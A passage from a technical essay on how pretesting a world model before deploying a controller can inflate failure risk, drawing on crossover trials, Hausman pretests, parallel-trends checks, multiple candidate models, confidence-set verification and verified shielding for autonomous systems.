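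The direction of the link between an assumption and safety matters. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, call an assumption safety-relevant if the system is rarely safe when the assumption fails. Violations of such an assumption predict trouble well, so monitoring it doesn't raise needless alarms. But a test-and-switch design needs undetected violations to be harmless, which this definition doesn't imply. In their experiments with a simulated car and an underwater vehicle, the product of two monitors' confidence scores overstated the chance of safety by up to about 18 percentage points at some confidence levels. Measurements with errors that large can't support a link at the level of one in 100,000.

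The best support for a linking assumption comes from how the engineers choose their test missions. If they pick 1,000 missions at random from those the system will carry out, and supervision does not affect what happens, the event rate is the same in the test and in service by design, and they don't need a theory of the environment to show it. But random selection covers only the missions on the list, not next winter's weather, a new type of vehicle on the road, or other drivers who change their behaviour once the system is common. Supervision can also lower the event rate in the test if a person in the vehicle steps in before a problem becomes a recorded event.

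### Why no test catches every wrong model

*On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* (Gao, Harshaw and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for one widely used class of models, no test can make linking assumptions unnecessary, however ingenious it is. These models describe randomised experiments in which treating one person may affect others, as when a vaccinated child protects a sibling. In each model, a person's outcome depends on everybody's treatments only through some summary, such as the number of treated neighbours.

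The simplest case shows how the proof works. The model under test is that the treatment affects no one, and the alternative is that it affects those who receive it. Outcomes lie between −1 and 1.

1. Build a world that fits the model by tossing a fair coin for each person. The person's outcome is 1 or −1 according to the coin, with or without treatment.
2. Build a world that violates it by tossing a coin for each person's outcome without treatment and making the outcome with treatment the opposite. The treatment now has the largest possible effect on everyone.
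3. Run any experiment. Each person is either treated or untreated, so the experimenter sees one outcome per person. In both cases the outcomes look like independent tosses of a fair coin.
4. Averaged over the coin tosses, any test therefore rejects equally often in the two cases. If it rejects right models with probability at most α, at least one of the badly wrong worlds passes with probability 1 − α or more.

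Gao and colleagues extend this to every pair of such models in which one is a special case of the other. The highest false-alarm rate and the highest probability of passing a wrong model always add up to at least one, so in the worst case the test does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. This remains true with more data, a better-designed experiment, or a restriction to models that are wrong by the largest possible amount.

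The theorem is about interference models, and many other tests have power. If the event rate is constant, 1,000 missions are almost certain to expose a rate of 0.01. But step 3 has a counterpart in safety testing. Just as the experimenter never sees the same person both treated and untreated, the engineers never see how a supervised mission would have gone without supervision, so a difference that appears only without supervision does not affect the test data.

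The running example assumes that missions are independent and that they all have the same event rate. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) proves that data cannot, in general, show whether observations are independent, because there are too many ways they might depend on one another. Even if the observations are independent, no test has power against every way the distribution might differ from one observation to the next.

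Tests become informative again once researchers narrow down the alternatives. Gao and colleagues show this with a test of whether people in a network affect one another. They assume that any effect is proportional to the fraction of a person's neighbours who receive the treatment. If that holds and nobody has too many neighbours, the probabilities of both kinds of error approach zero as the experiment grows. They advise researchers to state which departures a test is meant to detect and to rule out the others from prior knowledge. Researchers who can't rule any out have to accept that a model that passes may still be wrong.

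The engineers in the running example made this kind of restriction by considering only worlds with independent missions and a constant event rate. That restriction let them calculate a worst case of 0.00037, but 1,000 supervised missions could not have shown that the assumptions were justified.

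## What two-stage procedures in medicine and economics have shown

Researchers in medicine and economics have long used a statistical equivalent of the test-and-switch design. They test an assumption, then use an efficient analysis that relies on it if it passes and a more cautious analysis if it fails. The assumption corresponds to the world model, the efficient analysis to the main controller, and the cautious analysis to the fallback. A failure is either a false positive (finding an effect that doesn't exist) or a confidence interval that misses the true value. The standard methods are meant to keep the failure rate at or below 5 per cent, so ε is 0.05.

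Statisticians study two-stage procedures mainly through calculations and simulations in which they set the true answer themselves, because the true answer behind real data is usually unknown. The results range from almost no harm to near-certain failure.

### Crossover trials and the fallback after a false alarm

In the simplest crossover trial, every patient takes two treatments, A and B, one after the other. A random half start with A and the rest with B. Comparing each patient's two results removes the variation between patients, so the trial needs fewer patients. But the comparison is biased if the first treatment still affects the second result and this carryover differs between the two groups.

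From the 1960s, statisticians recommended a two-stage procedure:

1. Add up each patient's two results and compare the totals between the groups. Everyone has had both treatments, so a difference in totals suggests unequal carryover. This test has little power, so the usual false-alarm rate is 10 per cent instead of 5.
2. If the totals do not differ significantly, compare the treatments within patients, using both periods.
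3. If they do, discard the second period and compare the two groups' first results, as in an ordinary trial.

When the statistician Stephen Senn joined a pharmaceutical company in 1987, its programmers had already automated all three steps. Two years later, Peter Freeman published the first analysis of the procedure as a whole. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) sets out the probabilities behind Freeman's result. The within-patient comparison is independent of the carryover test, but the first-period comparison is correlated with it because both use the first-period results. That correlation is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between a patient's two results.

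When there is neither carryover nor a difference between the treatments, the test passes 90 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent of those cases give a false positive, which contributes 4.5 percentage points to the overall false-positive rate. The fallback contributes another 2.5 points if ρ is close to 0 and 5 points if it is close to 1. The procedure therefore has a false-positive rate between 7 and 9.5 per cent.

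Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, simulated 1,000 such trials with 24 patients each and a ρ of 0.7. The carryover test gave a false alarm in 99 of them, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison then found a treatment difference that didn't exist. In the 901 trials that passed, the within-patient comparison made this mistake only 43 times (4.8 per cent). The world model was right in all 1,000 trials and the main analysis had about the error rate it should, but the fallback was wrong almost half the time when it was used.

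Senn explains that when there is no carryover, the totals can differ only because chance put more of the patients who would do badly anyway into one group. This imbalance does not affect within-patient comparisons, but it can greatly distort first-period comparisons. The procedure therefore switches to first-period comparisons just when the groups are unbalanced.

The same thing can happen to the fallback of a safety-critical system. Suppose engineers prove that the fallback would fail with probability at most φ, averaged over all conditions. If the model is right and the test rejects it with probability exactly α, then

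P_M(F | reject) = P_M(F and reject) / α ≤ φ / α

For the crossover trial, this limit is 0.05/0.10, or 50 per cent, and Senn's simulation came close to it. In the running example, α is about 0.01, so a fallback that fails once in 1,000 missions on average could fail as often as once in ten missions after a rejection. This might happen if the fallback performs badly in storms, and a storm causes the event that triggers the rejection and then lasts into the next mission.

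The earlier figure for the whole procedure when the model is right, ε + αφ, depends on φ still holding after a rejection. If φ is only an average, the total can be as high as ε + φ. In the running example that is 0.00101, or 101 times the proved number. To rule this out, engineers have to prove the fallback's bound for the conditions in which the test rejects.

Freeman concluded that the two-stage procedure was too misleading for practical use, and most statisticians now agree. But Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, reports still seeing it more than 30 years later. *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, for example, found significant carryover on a calculation task and therefore used only the first period for that task. The trial tested for carryover by comparing patients' scores just before each treatment, so Senn's error rates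 may not apply to it.

Kabaila and Giri also constructed an interval that uses a belief in zero carryover but still covers the true value 95 per cent of the time if the belief is wrong. In their example, patients vary as much from one another as a single patient's results vary by chance, and most of the gain in precision comes from treating zero carryover as certain. If the researchers could be certain of it, using both periods would cut the interval's squared length to 25 per cent of what the first period alone gives. Without that certainty, the new interval's squared length is about 85 per cent of the first-period figure when there is no carryover, and as much as 112 per cent when there is some.

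### Carryover that the test misses

Political scientists have recently started using a similar design in surveys. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, study a survey that asked 453 people about government spending twice, once using the word "welfare" and once using "assistance to the poor", in random order. If a test finds no difference in carryover between the two orders, researchers pool both answers. Otherwise, they use only the first.

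The interval from this procedure covers the true effect 92.4 per cent of the time when there is no carryover gap, but only 43.3 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.19 on the survey's three-point scale. Pooling shifts the estimate by half the gap, or 0.095, which is almost three times the estimate's standard error of 0.033. The carryover test has a standard error of about 0.12, so it misses a gap of 0.19 about two times in three. A carryover gap can therefore be large enough to seriously bias the pooled estimate but too small for the test to detect reliably.

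More data can reduce coverage before improving it. In simulations, Liu and Zhang fixed the carryover gap at a value estimated from other survey experiments and increased the sample. Coverage fell to about 37 per cent because the pooled interval was narrowing around the wrong value, and it recovered only when the test began to reject almost every time. With about 2,900 respondents, the procedure chose the fallback in more than 99 per cent of simulations, which made it reliable but meant it no longer gained anything from the second answers.

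They add that under conditions common in social science, a sample large enough to detect a harmful carryover gap is also large enough to detect the treatment effect from the first answers alone. The running example has a similar feature. Its worst-case failure probability of 1/(e·n) depends only on the number of test missions n, not on the event rate in the model. If the engineers run enough test missions to bring this down to 0.00001, they no longer need the modelled event rate to justify that figure, though they still need the proof that nothing else can go wrong.

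Published conclusions can still be correct when coverage is low. Liu and Zhang examined significant results from eight papers and found that the carryover gap would have to average about 1.17 times the estimated effect to overturn them, while the estimated gaps averaged 0.35 times the effect. Most findings about the direction of an effect would therefore hold, even where the interval for its size is unreliable.

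### Hausman pretests

Economists often want to know how one variable affects another, such as how schooling affects wages, but can't run an experiment. An ordinary regression (ordinary least squares, or OLS) gives a precise estimate, but the estimate is biased if an unmeasured factor like ability affects both. A more cautious method, two-stage least squares (2SLS), relies on an instrument, a variable that affects wages only through schooling. Distance to the nearest college might be one. 2SLS uses only the variation in schooling that the instrument explains, so its estimates are much less precise.

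The Hausman test compares the OLS and 2SLS estimates. If they are close, the economist uses OLS, and otherwise 2SLS. Guggenberger (2008), in *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Size of Hypothesis Tests*, calculated the size of this two-stage procedure, meaning its highest false-positive rate in any world the assumptions allow. For the range of worlds economists realistically face, the size approaches 1 in large samples, so in some of those worlds a procedure meant to have an error rate of 5 per cent almost always rejects a true hypothesis.

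Suppose, for example, that the standard error of 2SLS is ten times that of OLS, and that unmeasured ability biases the OLS estimate by five of its own standard errors. A test based on OLS will then reject the true value more than 99 per cent of the time. But the difference between the two estimates has a standard error almost ten times that of OLS, so the bias shifts the Hausman test by only about half a standard error, and the test detects the problem only 8 per cent of the time. In the other 92 per cent of cases, the economist uses OLS and almost always reaches a false conclusion. Some of the 8 per cent also lead to a false conclusion, because when the Hausman test rejects, the imprecise 2SLS estimate is often far from the true value by chance.

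A larger sample doesn't improve the worst case. A large enough sample would expose any fixed bias, but OLS also becomes more precise as the sample grows, so a smaller bias is enough to distort its results, and the test misses that smaller bias just as often. In *Pretesting for regressor exogeneity*, a summary of a talk, Guggenberger reports that the same problem occurs at realistic sample sizes. *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size of a hypothesis test* gives a similar result for panel data, which follow the same people or firms over time. There the Hausman test determines which of two methods is used to handle lasting differences between those people or firms, and the size is again 1.

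In the running example, a longer test does reduce the worst case, because harm there means failure on one mission and a rarer event causes less of it. This changes if service grows along with testing. With a perfect fallback, the probability that a system passes n test missions and then fails at least once in m service missions is

(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − p)^m]

If m equals n, the largest value of this expression over all event rates p is 25 per cent however long the test, just as it was for 1,000 missions of each. It rises to about 72 per cent if service lasts ten times as long as the test, and to about 95 per cent if service lasts a hundred times as long. Extending the test in proportion to the planned service life therefore does not reduce the worst-case chance that a system passes and later fails.

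Guggenberger also calculated that the size among cases that pass the Hausman test is 1 even when the instruments are strong, because a bias large enough to make OLS fail almost every time still has some chance of being missed by the Hausman test. The result is the same in the running example for systems that have passed, when nothing limits the event rate.

Guggenberger advises skipping the pretest and always using 2SLS, or a more robust test if the instrument may be weak. For a safety-critical system, this would mean always running the fallback, which few owners would accept if the fallback keeps the vehicle in the depot.

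### Instruments that agree on a wrong answer

The 2SLS estimate itself depends on the assumption that the instruments affect the outcome only through the variable of interest. Economists with more instruments than they need can check whether the instruments agree, using a test of overidentifying restrictions. In *On the size distortion of tests after an overidentifying restrictions pretest*, Guggenberger and Kumar (2012) found that the probability that this pretest passes and the main test then gives a false positive can be as high as one minus the pretest's false-alarm rate, or 95 per cent for a pretest at the 5 per cent level.

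Their result doesn't require weak instruments. If every instrument is invalid in a way that shifts its estimate by the same amount, the estimates agree but are wrong, and the pretest rejects no more often than it would if all the instruments were valid. The 95 per cent figure matches the earlier worst case in which test missions follow the model exactly and every service mission fails.

Safety engineers can make the same mistake by checking a world model against two simulators built from the same road data. All three may leave out the same forklifts, so their agreement would be no evidence that the forklifts don't exist.

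### How passing a test can increase bias

Economists who use the difference-in-differences method usually check whether the two groups' trends were parallel before the policy. *Pre-test with Caution* (Roth, 2022) examines how well this check works in practice. Roth searched three leading journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with the relevant kind of plot, but only 12 had the data and other features he needed.

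Roth simulated data that matched each study's number of periods and statistical noise, then added a steadily growing difference in trends. The slope was just steep enough for the usual check to detect it half the time. In the worst of the 12 cases, the 95 per cent interval for the policy's average effect contained the true value in only 24 per cent of all simulated data sets, and in 13 per cent of those that passed the check.

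Passing the check made the interval less reliable in nine of the 12 cases and more reliable in two. Among data sets that passed, the additional bias was up to 103 per cent of the original bias for the effect in the first period after the policy, and up to 48 per cent for the average effect over all later periods. When Roth simulated data in which the parallel-trends assumption held, intervals from data sets that passed missed the true effect between 1 and 5 per cent of the time, so selection did no harm in that case.

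To explain how selection can increase bias, Roth uses an example with one estimate from before the policy and one from after. Each measures the gap between the two groups relative to the gap in a baseline period just before the policy. Suppose the policy has no effect, but the gap grows by d each period. The earlier estimate then averages −d and the later one +d. If the two are equally precise, then by symmetry the check detects the trend exactly as often as the later interval misses the true effect of zero. So if the check has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the trend, the interval is wrong 50 per cent of the time, ten times the nominal rate.

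Selection then adds to this upward bias. To pass, the earlier estimate has to be closer to zero than its average of −d, which can happen when the baseline gap is unusually small by chance. The later estimate subtracts the same baseline gap, so an unusually small gap raises that estimate too.

The size of the increase follows from a formula that Roth proves. For normally distributed estimates,

added bias = (covariance of the two estimates / variance of the earlier one) × (shift in the earlier estimate's mean caused by passing)

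If the noise is the same size in each period and independent between periods, the first factor is one half. If the check detects the trend half the time, d is about 1.96 standard errors, and passing the check shifts the mean of the earlier estimate by 0.80 standard errors. The bias of the later estimate therefore rises from 1.96 to 2.36 standard errors, an increase of about 20 per cent, and the interval excludes the true value two-thirds of the time instead of half.

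With equal noise and positive correlation of this kind, the increase occurs for any trend that keeps moving in one direction. It may not occur when the trend changes direction, as in job-training programmes, where participants' earnings often dip shortly before they enrol.

A safety test can similarly share a baseline with deployment. Suppose engineers calibrate a distance sensor once, before the test. If a chance calibration error makes a hazard look less serious, the model is more likely to pass, and the controller then uses the same miscalibrated sensor during deployment. Recalibrating independently before deployment would remove this link.

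A journal that publishes only studies that pass the check may still reduce the average bias, because studies with a trend fail more often. In the two-period example, if half of all studies have the trend and the others have parallel trends, screening lowers the average bias by about 17 per cent. If nine in ten have the trend, screening raises the average bias by about 10 per cent, because few studies are sound and the biased studies that pass are more biased, on average, than biased studies as a whole. A regulator who licenses only systems whose models pass would face the same trade-off.

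Roth's results have limits. The slopes came from the power calculation, so the 24 per cent describes what could go unnoticed, not how biased the published study is. All 12 papers appeared in leading journals, which may favour studies whose checks have little power.

### Cases where testing first works well

Shamsudheen and Hennig simulated a two-stage procedure in which a normality test decides between a t-test and a rank-based test, and their results were much more favourable. They drew samples of 20 and 30 observations from four distributions, 100,000 times each, and recorded how often each method found a nonexistent difference or missed a real one.

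| Distribution of the data | False positives, testing first | Missed differences, always t-test | Missed differences, always rank test | Missed differences, testing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| Heavy-tailed | 5.2% | 41.3% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Exponential | 4.8% | 33.9% | 48.5% | 48.5% |
| Moderately skewed | 5.3% | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.4% |

The false-positive rate stayed close to 5 per cent in every case. With heavy-tailed data, testing first detected most of the differences that the t-test missed, and with normal data it missed no more than the t-test did. Exponential data were the exception, because the normality test correctly rejected the model most of the time, but the procedure then switched to a method that performed worse on those data.

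A theorem in the same paper gives conditions under which testing first misses fewer real differences than either method alone. Data sets come from a world M, where the model is right, with probability λ, and otherwise from one particular world Q, where it is wrong. The theorem assumes that

- the main method has more power than the fallback in M, by Δ_M,
- the fallback has more power than the main method in Q, by Δ_Q,
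- the model test rejects more often in Q than in M, and
- in both worlds, the result of the model test is independent of the result of either method.

The two methods do equally well on average when λ = Δ_Q/(Δ_M + Δ_Q). At that point, testing first improves on both by

Δ_M × Δ_Q / (Δ_M + Δ_Q) × [P_Q(reject) − P_M(reject)]

which is positive under the assumptions. The conclusion survives if independence holds only approximately. In the simulation, if 92 per cent of data sets are normal and the rest heavy-tailed, each method alone misses 10.6 per cent of real differences, while testing first misses 9.4 per cent. Testing first beats both as long as more than about 45 per cent of the data sets are normal.

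The theorem concerns power and doesn't limit false positives, but its algebra works for any kind of failure. In the running example, suppose the model is right with probability 0.90, the event rate must be 0.01 if the model is wrong, and the fallback fails once in 1,000 missions. The main controller and the fallback would each fail about once in 1,000 missions if used alone. Testing first reduces the failure rate to about 0.12 in 1,000 missions.

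If the wrong event rate is 0.0001 instead, the second assumption no longer holds. The main controller is still ten times safer than the fallback, so every rejection makes matters worse, as it did with the exponential data. The whole procedure then fails with probability 0.00019, nearly twice the main controller's rate.

### Conditions that separate harm from safety

A preliminary test most needs power against errors that damage the main method, and can have low power against errors that hardly affect it. A Hausman test can miss a bias of five standard errors 92 per cent of the time. The normality test usually caught the heavy tails that made the t-test miss real differences. It often missed moderate skewness, but the skewness did little harm.

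General tests of fit often miss the violations that matter for the main method. The t-test assumes that two groups vary equally, and work described in Shamsudheen and Hennig's review found that the standard check of this assumption is ineffective at detecting the inequalities that matter for the t-test. A more successful approach is to run both the t-test and the rank test, and choose the rank test when their results differ greatly. The review also reports repeated advice to test assumptions at a significance level above 5 per cent, such as 15 or 20, because the tests otherwise tend to miss violations that harm the main method. A higher level causes more false alarms, which may do serious harm in a safety-critical system with a poor fallback.

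Correlation between the test and the later analysis also causes harm, but harm can occur without it. The correlation explains the crossover trial's failures after a false alarm and the extra bias in Roth's example. In the Hausman case, however, the OLS estimate and the pretest are independent in large samples when the bias is small, and the procedure still fails almost every time. Testing on one set of missions and deploying on independent ones removes the correlation but doesn't increase the test's power.

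### Differences between statistical errors and system failures

The inflation factors from medicine and economics can't be applied directly to safety proofs. An error rate that starts at 5 per cent can rise at most twentyfold, a limit the Hausman procedure reaches, whereas a failure probability of 0.00001 can rise by a factor of 100,000. The crossover trial's error rate less than doubles, from 5 to at most 9.5 per cent, but that adds up to 4.5 percentage points, which is far too much for a safety case at the level of one in 100,000.

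The favourable results are also hard to transfer to safety proofs. Shamsudheen and Hennig's theorem compares averages over worlds with known frequencies, and it shows only that testing first is better than two alternatives, not that it meets a required bound. The t-test tolerates moderate skewness because averages of many observations are nearly normal, but that approximation is least accurate for very rare outcomes. An inflation factor of 1.06 at an error rate of 5 per cent could be far larger at 0.001 per cent. The simulation couldn't have revealed this, because 100,000 runs at that rate would produce about one failure. Distinguishing a factor of 1.06 from 1 would take about 250 million runs.

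## Choosing one model from many survivors, or verifying against all of them

In the two-stage procedures used in medicine and economics, researchers test one assumption and use one alternative method if it fails. Engineers who build world models often have many candidates to test. They can base the system on one model that passes, or keep every model that passes and prove the system safe in each. Adding candidates makes the first approach riskier, but it makes the second more cautious without making it less safe.

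### How the risk grows with the number of candidates

Suppose engineers have 20 candidate world models, each with its own controller and a proof like the one in the running example. Each proof relies on some kind of event, a different kind for each controller, happening only once in 100,000 missions. All 20 models are wrong, and the actual rate is 0.003 per mission in each case. The engineers run 1,000 supervised missions with each controller and drop any model whose missions include an event. A wrong model then passes with probability 0.05. The tests use separate missions, so the probability that at least one wrong model passes is

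1 − (1 − 0.05)^20 = 0.64

Each test rejects its wrong model 95 per cent of the time, but the engineers still end up with at least one wrong model nearly two-thirds of the time.

Suppose they deploy one of the survivors, or a perfect fallback if there are none. With K wrong models that all have the same actual event rate p, the whole-procedure failure probability is

p × [1 − (1 − (1 − p)^1000)^K]

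| Wrong candidates K | Chance that at least one passes if p is 0.003 | Worst whole-procedure failure probability over all p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.00037 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.0034 |

Increasing the number of candidates from one to a hundred raises the worst case only about ninefold, because nearly all the candidates would fail the test if event rates were high enough to do much more damage.

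How the engineers choose among the survivors also matters. Suppose there is a twenty-first model that is right and always passes. It includes a hazard that the others leave out, so its proof gives a failure probability of 0.001, while each of the others gives 0.00001. If the engineers pick a survivor at random, they choose a wrong model 37 per cent of the time. If they pick the survivor with the lowest proved failure probability, they choose a wrong model whenever one has survived, which happens 64 per cent of the time. Leaving out a real hazard lowers the proved failure probability and including an invented one raises it, so choosing the lowest favours models that leave out hazards.

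### Candidates written by AI

AI systems can now easily write many candidate world models. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five large language models (LLMs) to turn written descriptions of situations into formal models with players, states, actions and probabilities. Nine of the situations were simple games for which the researchers had written a reference model. Each LLM modelled each of these games three times, giving 135 models.

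A mechanical audit checked that each model ran and was internally consistent, for example that its probabilities added up to one. Of the 135 models, 134 passed, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The share of exact matches was 20.7 per cent before the audit and 20.9 per cent after it. The models that passed had an average structural agreement of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

An earlier check, run as the models were generated, initially rejected 11 of the 135. All 135 passed after rounds of repair, which brought the total to 165 attempts. Revising a model until it passes is also a form of selection, because each revision is a new candidate and the engineers keep only the one that passes.

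In the games, the LLMs mostly added elements absent from the reference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 produced 27 models that all passed the audit, but their average agreement was the lowest among the five LLMs. In one game, it added bids that the rules excluded and expanded a compact model to 101 states. In more open-ended situations, such as decisions about scarce resources, four of the five LLMs more often left out expected elements. Omissions are usually more dangerous for a safety proof, because a hazard missing from the model cannot raise the proved failure probability.

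These results don't show how often an AI-written model would make a safety proof wrong. Djaffal and colleagues point out that a situation can have several reasonable formal models, and their score penalises a model that merely splits one state into two. They also didn't measure the effect on plans or safety calculations. The audit didn't compare any model with real-world data, so it was a weaker filter than the 1,000 missions in the running example.

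### Correcting for wrong passes instead of false alarms

The standard remedy for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the probability of any false alarm among K tests at α by running each test with a false-alarm rate of α/K. This suits a search for effective drugs, where the null hypothesis is that a drug does nothing and a false alarm leads doctors to prescribe a useless one. With world models, the null hypothesis is that the model is right, and engineers act on the model when the test does not reject it. The dangerous error is passing a wrong model, which the Bonferroni correction makes more likely.

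With 20 candidates and an overall false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, each test could have a false-alarm rate of at most 0.0005. The rule that allows no events has a false-alarm rate of 0.00995, which is too high, so the engineers would have to let a model pass with one event. A wrong model with an event rate of 0.003 would then pass 20 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 20 passes would rise from 64 to 99 per cent.

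The correction should limit wrong passes instead. Let δ be the largest acceptable probability that any model with an actual event rate of p or more survives. One such model passes n missions without an event with probability at most (1 − p)^n, which is less than e^(−np). The probability that at least one of K models passes can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is enough that

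K × e^(−np) ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(K/δ)/p

With p at 0.001 and δ at 0.01, this requires about 4,600 missions for one candidate and 9,200 for 100. Every tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 2,300. The sum of the probabilities is an upper limit even if the tests are related, so 9,200 missions are enough if the same set can test every model. But if each model has its own controller, each controller has to complete 9,200 missions, or 920,000 for all 100.

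The longer test also rejects more right models, about 9 per cent of them at 9,200 missions. The correction can't restore the original safety claim either, because it only removes models whose event rate is at least 0.001. To remove those with a rate of 0.00001 or more, the engineers would need 921,000 missions without an event for each of 100 candidates. A right model would have about nine events in that many missions and would almost certainly fail.

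This correction deals with wrong survivors, whereas simultaneous inference makes estimates valid whichever model the engineers select.

### Proving safety in every survivor

Engineers can avoid choosing one survivor by verifying a controller against all of them. They test each candidate model with a false-alarm rate of at most α, then look for a controller that provably fails with probability at most ε in every surviving model, whatever the test record. If they find none, the system uses its fallback, which this derivation again assumes to be perfect.

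Suppose the true world is one of the candidates.

1. The test rejects the true world with probability at most α. In the worst case, the system fails every time this happens.
2. Otherwise the true world is among the survivors. The controller is safe in every survivor, so it fails in the true world with probability at most ε.

Adding the two cases gives

P(F) ≤ P(the test rejects the true world) + P(F and the true world survives) ≤ α + ε

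This bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so α needs no correction for it, even if there are infinitely many. Only one candidate is true, and the argument fails only if the test rejects that one. Rejecting any other model does no harm, and a false model that passes only adds another world in which the engineers must prove the controller safe.

The models that survive a test with false-alarm rate α form a confidence set, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − α. Statisticians call this method "test inversion."

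A formula that the statisticians Berger and Boos published in 1994 has the same structure. A test's p-value can depend on an unknown quantity that isn't of interest. The highest p-value over all possible values of that quantity is valid, but *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026), which applies Berger and Boos's method, notes that that maximum can be overly conservative. Berger and Boos instead take the highest p-value over a confidence set for the quantity and add the set's error rate. *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) explains that adding the error rate keeps the result valid.

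The addition hardly matters in most statistical work. *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014) gives an example in which a 99.9 per cent interval leads to a p-value of 0.17 when the true one is 0.16. An error rate of 0.001 is small compared with 0.16, but it is a hundred times the failure probability in the running example.

### The running example with a set of models

Suppose the candidates are all worlds in which missions are independent and the event rate p is constant. After 1,000 missions without an event, the engineers reject every p that gives this record a probability below α. With α = 0.05, every event rate up to 0.003 survives. The controller fails whenever an event occurs, so the smallest ε that holds in every surviving world is 0.003. The certified failure probability for the whole procedure is 0.05 + 0.003 = 0.053.

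| α | Highest surviving event rate (ε) | Certified failure probability (α + ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0030 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 0.0046 | 0.015 |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 0.0079 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 0.0093 |

The best choice of α is 1/n, here 0.001, which gives a total of about 0.008. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the first term fiftyfold and little more than doubles the second. *Constructing Ensembles of Pseudo-Experiments*, on searches for new particles, shows a similar tradeoff, in which cutting the error rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 widens the interval for a background rate only from 2.64 to 3.66. According to the same paper, researchers must choose the error rate and the set before they see the data. The engineers can do this because 1/n depends only on the planned length of the test.

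Even at its best, the certified figure is about 21 times the exact worst case of 0.00037. The exact calculation multiplies the event rate in each possible world by the probability that the model passes the test there. The α + ε bound instead adds two pessimistic allowances. The first is the highest surviving event rate, 0.0069, which treats every system in such a world as if it were in service, although only one in 1,000 would pass the test. The second treats every wrongful rejection of the true world as a certain failure, although if the true event rate were 0.01, a system that passed would fail on only one mission in 100. The looser bound is easier to use because engineers don't have to work out how likely the model is to pass in each possible world, which they can rarely do for a complicated model.

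The bound gets looser over longer service. The highest surviving event rate is the one at which 1,000 clean missions have probability α. At that rate, the probability of at least one failure in another 1,000 missions is 1 − α. Adding α gives 1, whichever α the engineers choose, so the bound guarantees nothing for a period of service as long as the test. The exact worst case for that period is 25 per cent.

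When ε is very small, α is the main obstacle. An α of 0.05 is 5,000 times the proved 0.00001, and reducing it lets in more dangerous worlds, which only more data can exclude. To certify 0.00001 in total, the engineers would need about 1.5 million missions without an event, whereas 36,800 are enough under the exact calculation. Even if the model is right, about 15 events would be expected in 1.5 million missions. The engineers could instead report the two numbers separately, as Peper and colleagues do for camera-guided systems, and claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails on at most 0.3 per cent of missions. This is easier to interpret than 0.053, but there is still a 5 per cent chance that the claim is false.

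### Sets that shrink as the system learns

An early system of this kind avoided the problem of α by using models without probabilities. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with a finite set of models, each of which describes by differential equations how the surroundings can move. Every model comes with a control program and a formal proof that the program is safe in that model. The system then repeats three steps:

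1. It takes an action that is safe according to every remaining model.
2. It observes what happens.
3. It removes any model under which the observed movement was impossible.

They prove by induction that the system is always safe if the initial set contains an accurate model. As long as the accurate model is in the set, the chosen action is safe under it, so the next state is safe. Whatever happens next is possible under the accurate model, so the system does not remove that model. In the terms of the earlier bound, α and ε are both zero.

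Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates by changing a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the controls or letting a stationary obstacle move in a circle. A larger set of candidates permits fewer actions, so a second version of the algorithm favours safe actions whose results can rule out a model. If every state has such an action for each wrong model, the set eventually shrinks to the accurate model.

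They tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. An unknown factor altered the car's acceleration. The system had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204. The result depends on the theorem's assumptions holding in the simulation. On a real road, one bad sensor reading could rule out the accurate model, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

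In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extend the method to noisy measurements. They prove a controller safe for any values of certain limits, such as the steepest slope a train may meet, and let the system tighten these limits as it collects data. Each new limit has some probability of being wrong, which the system deducts from a fixed safety budget, typically one in a million. When the budget runs out, the system stops tightening the limits. The whole run is safe with a probability of at least one minus the budget, provided the environment fits the specification.

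The budget replaces α, and it can be tiny because of the quantity the system estimates. With normally distributed noise of known size, reducing the error rate from 5 per cent to one in ten million makes the safety margin only about three times as wide. A train that leaves enough braking distance for the steepest plausible slope will not overrun, so ε is zero. The engineers in the running example have no such margin, because their controller cannot survive an event. But such a small α is valid only if the noise follows the assumed distribution even for events as rare as one in ten million, which is hard to check.

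Feng and colleagues also guard against selection within the system. The part that decides which measurements to combine has access to a list of the available ones but not to their values, so it can't discard the unfavourable ones. The system may not reuse a measurement in a later control step, because the earlier value may have influenced where the system is now. In simulations with budgets between one in 1,000 and one in ten million, the protected systems never crashed. In a task based on aircraft collision avoidance, unprotected systems crashed 987 times on average during training. The protected system scored 6.6 on that task, almost as well as the unprotected ones at 6.7, while a version that couldn't tighten its limits scored 4.5.

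### Verification against credal sets

When models include probabilities, engineers can keep a credal set, the set of all probability models they still consider possible. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) traces the idea to Isaac Levi in 1980 and Peter Walley in 1991. The paper gives the usual definition as a closed and convex set of distributions, meaning one that includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. Engineers judge a controller by its worst result under any model in the set.

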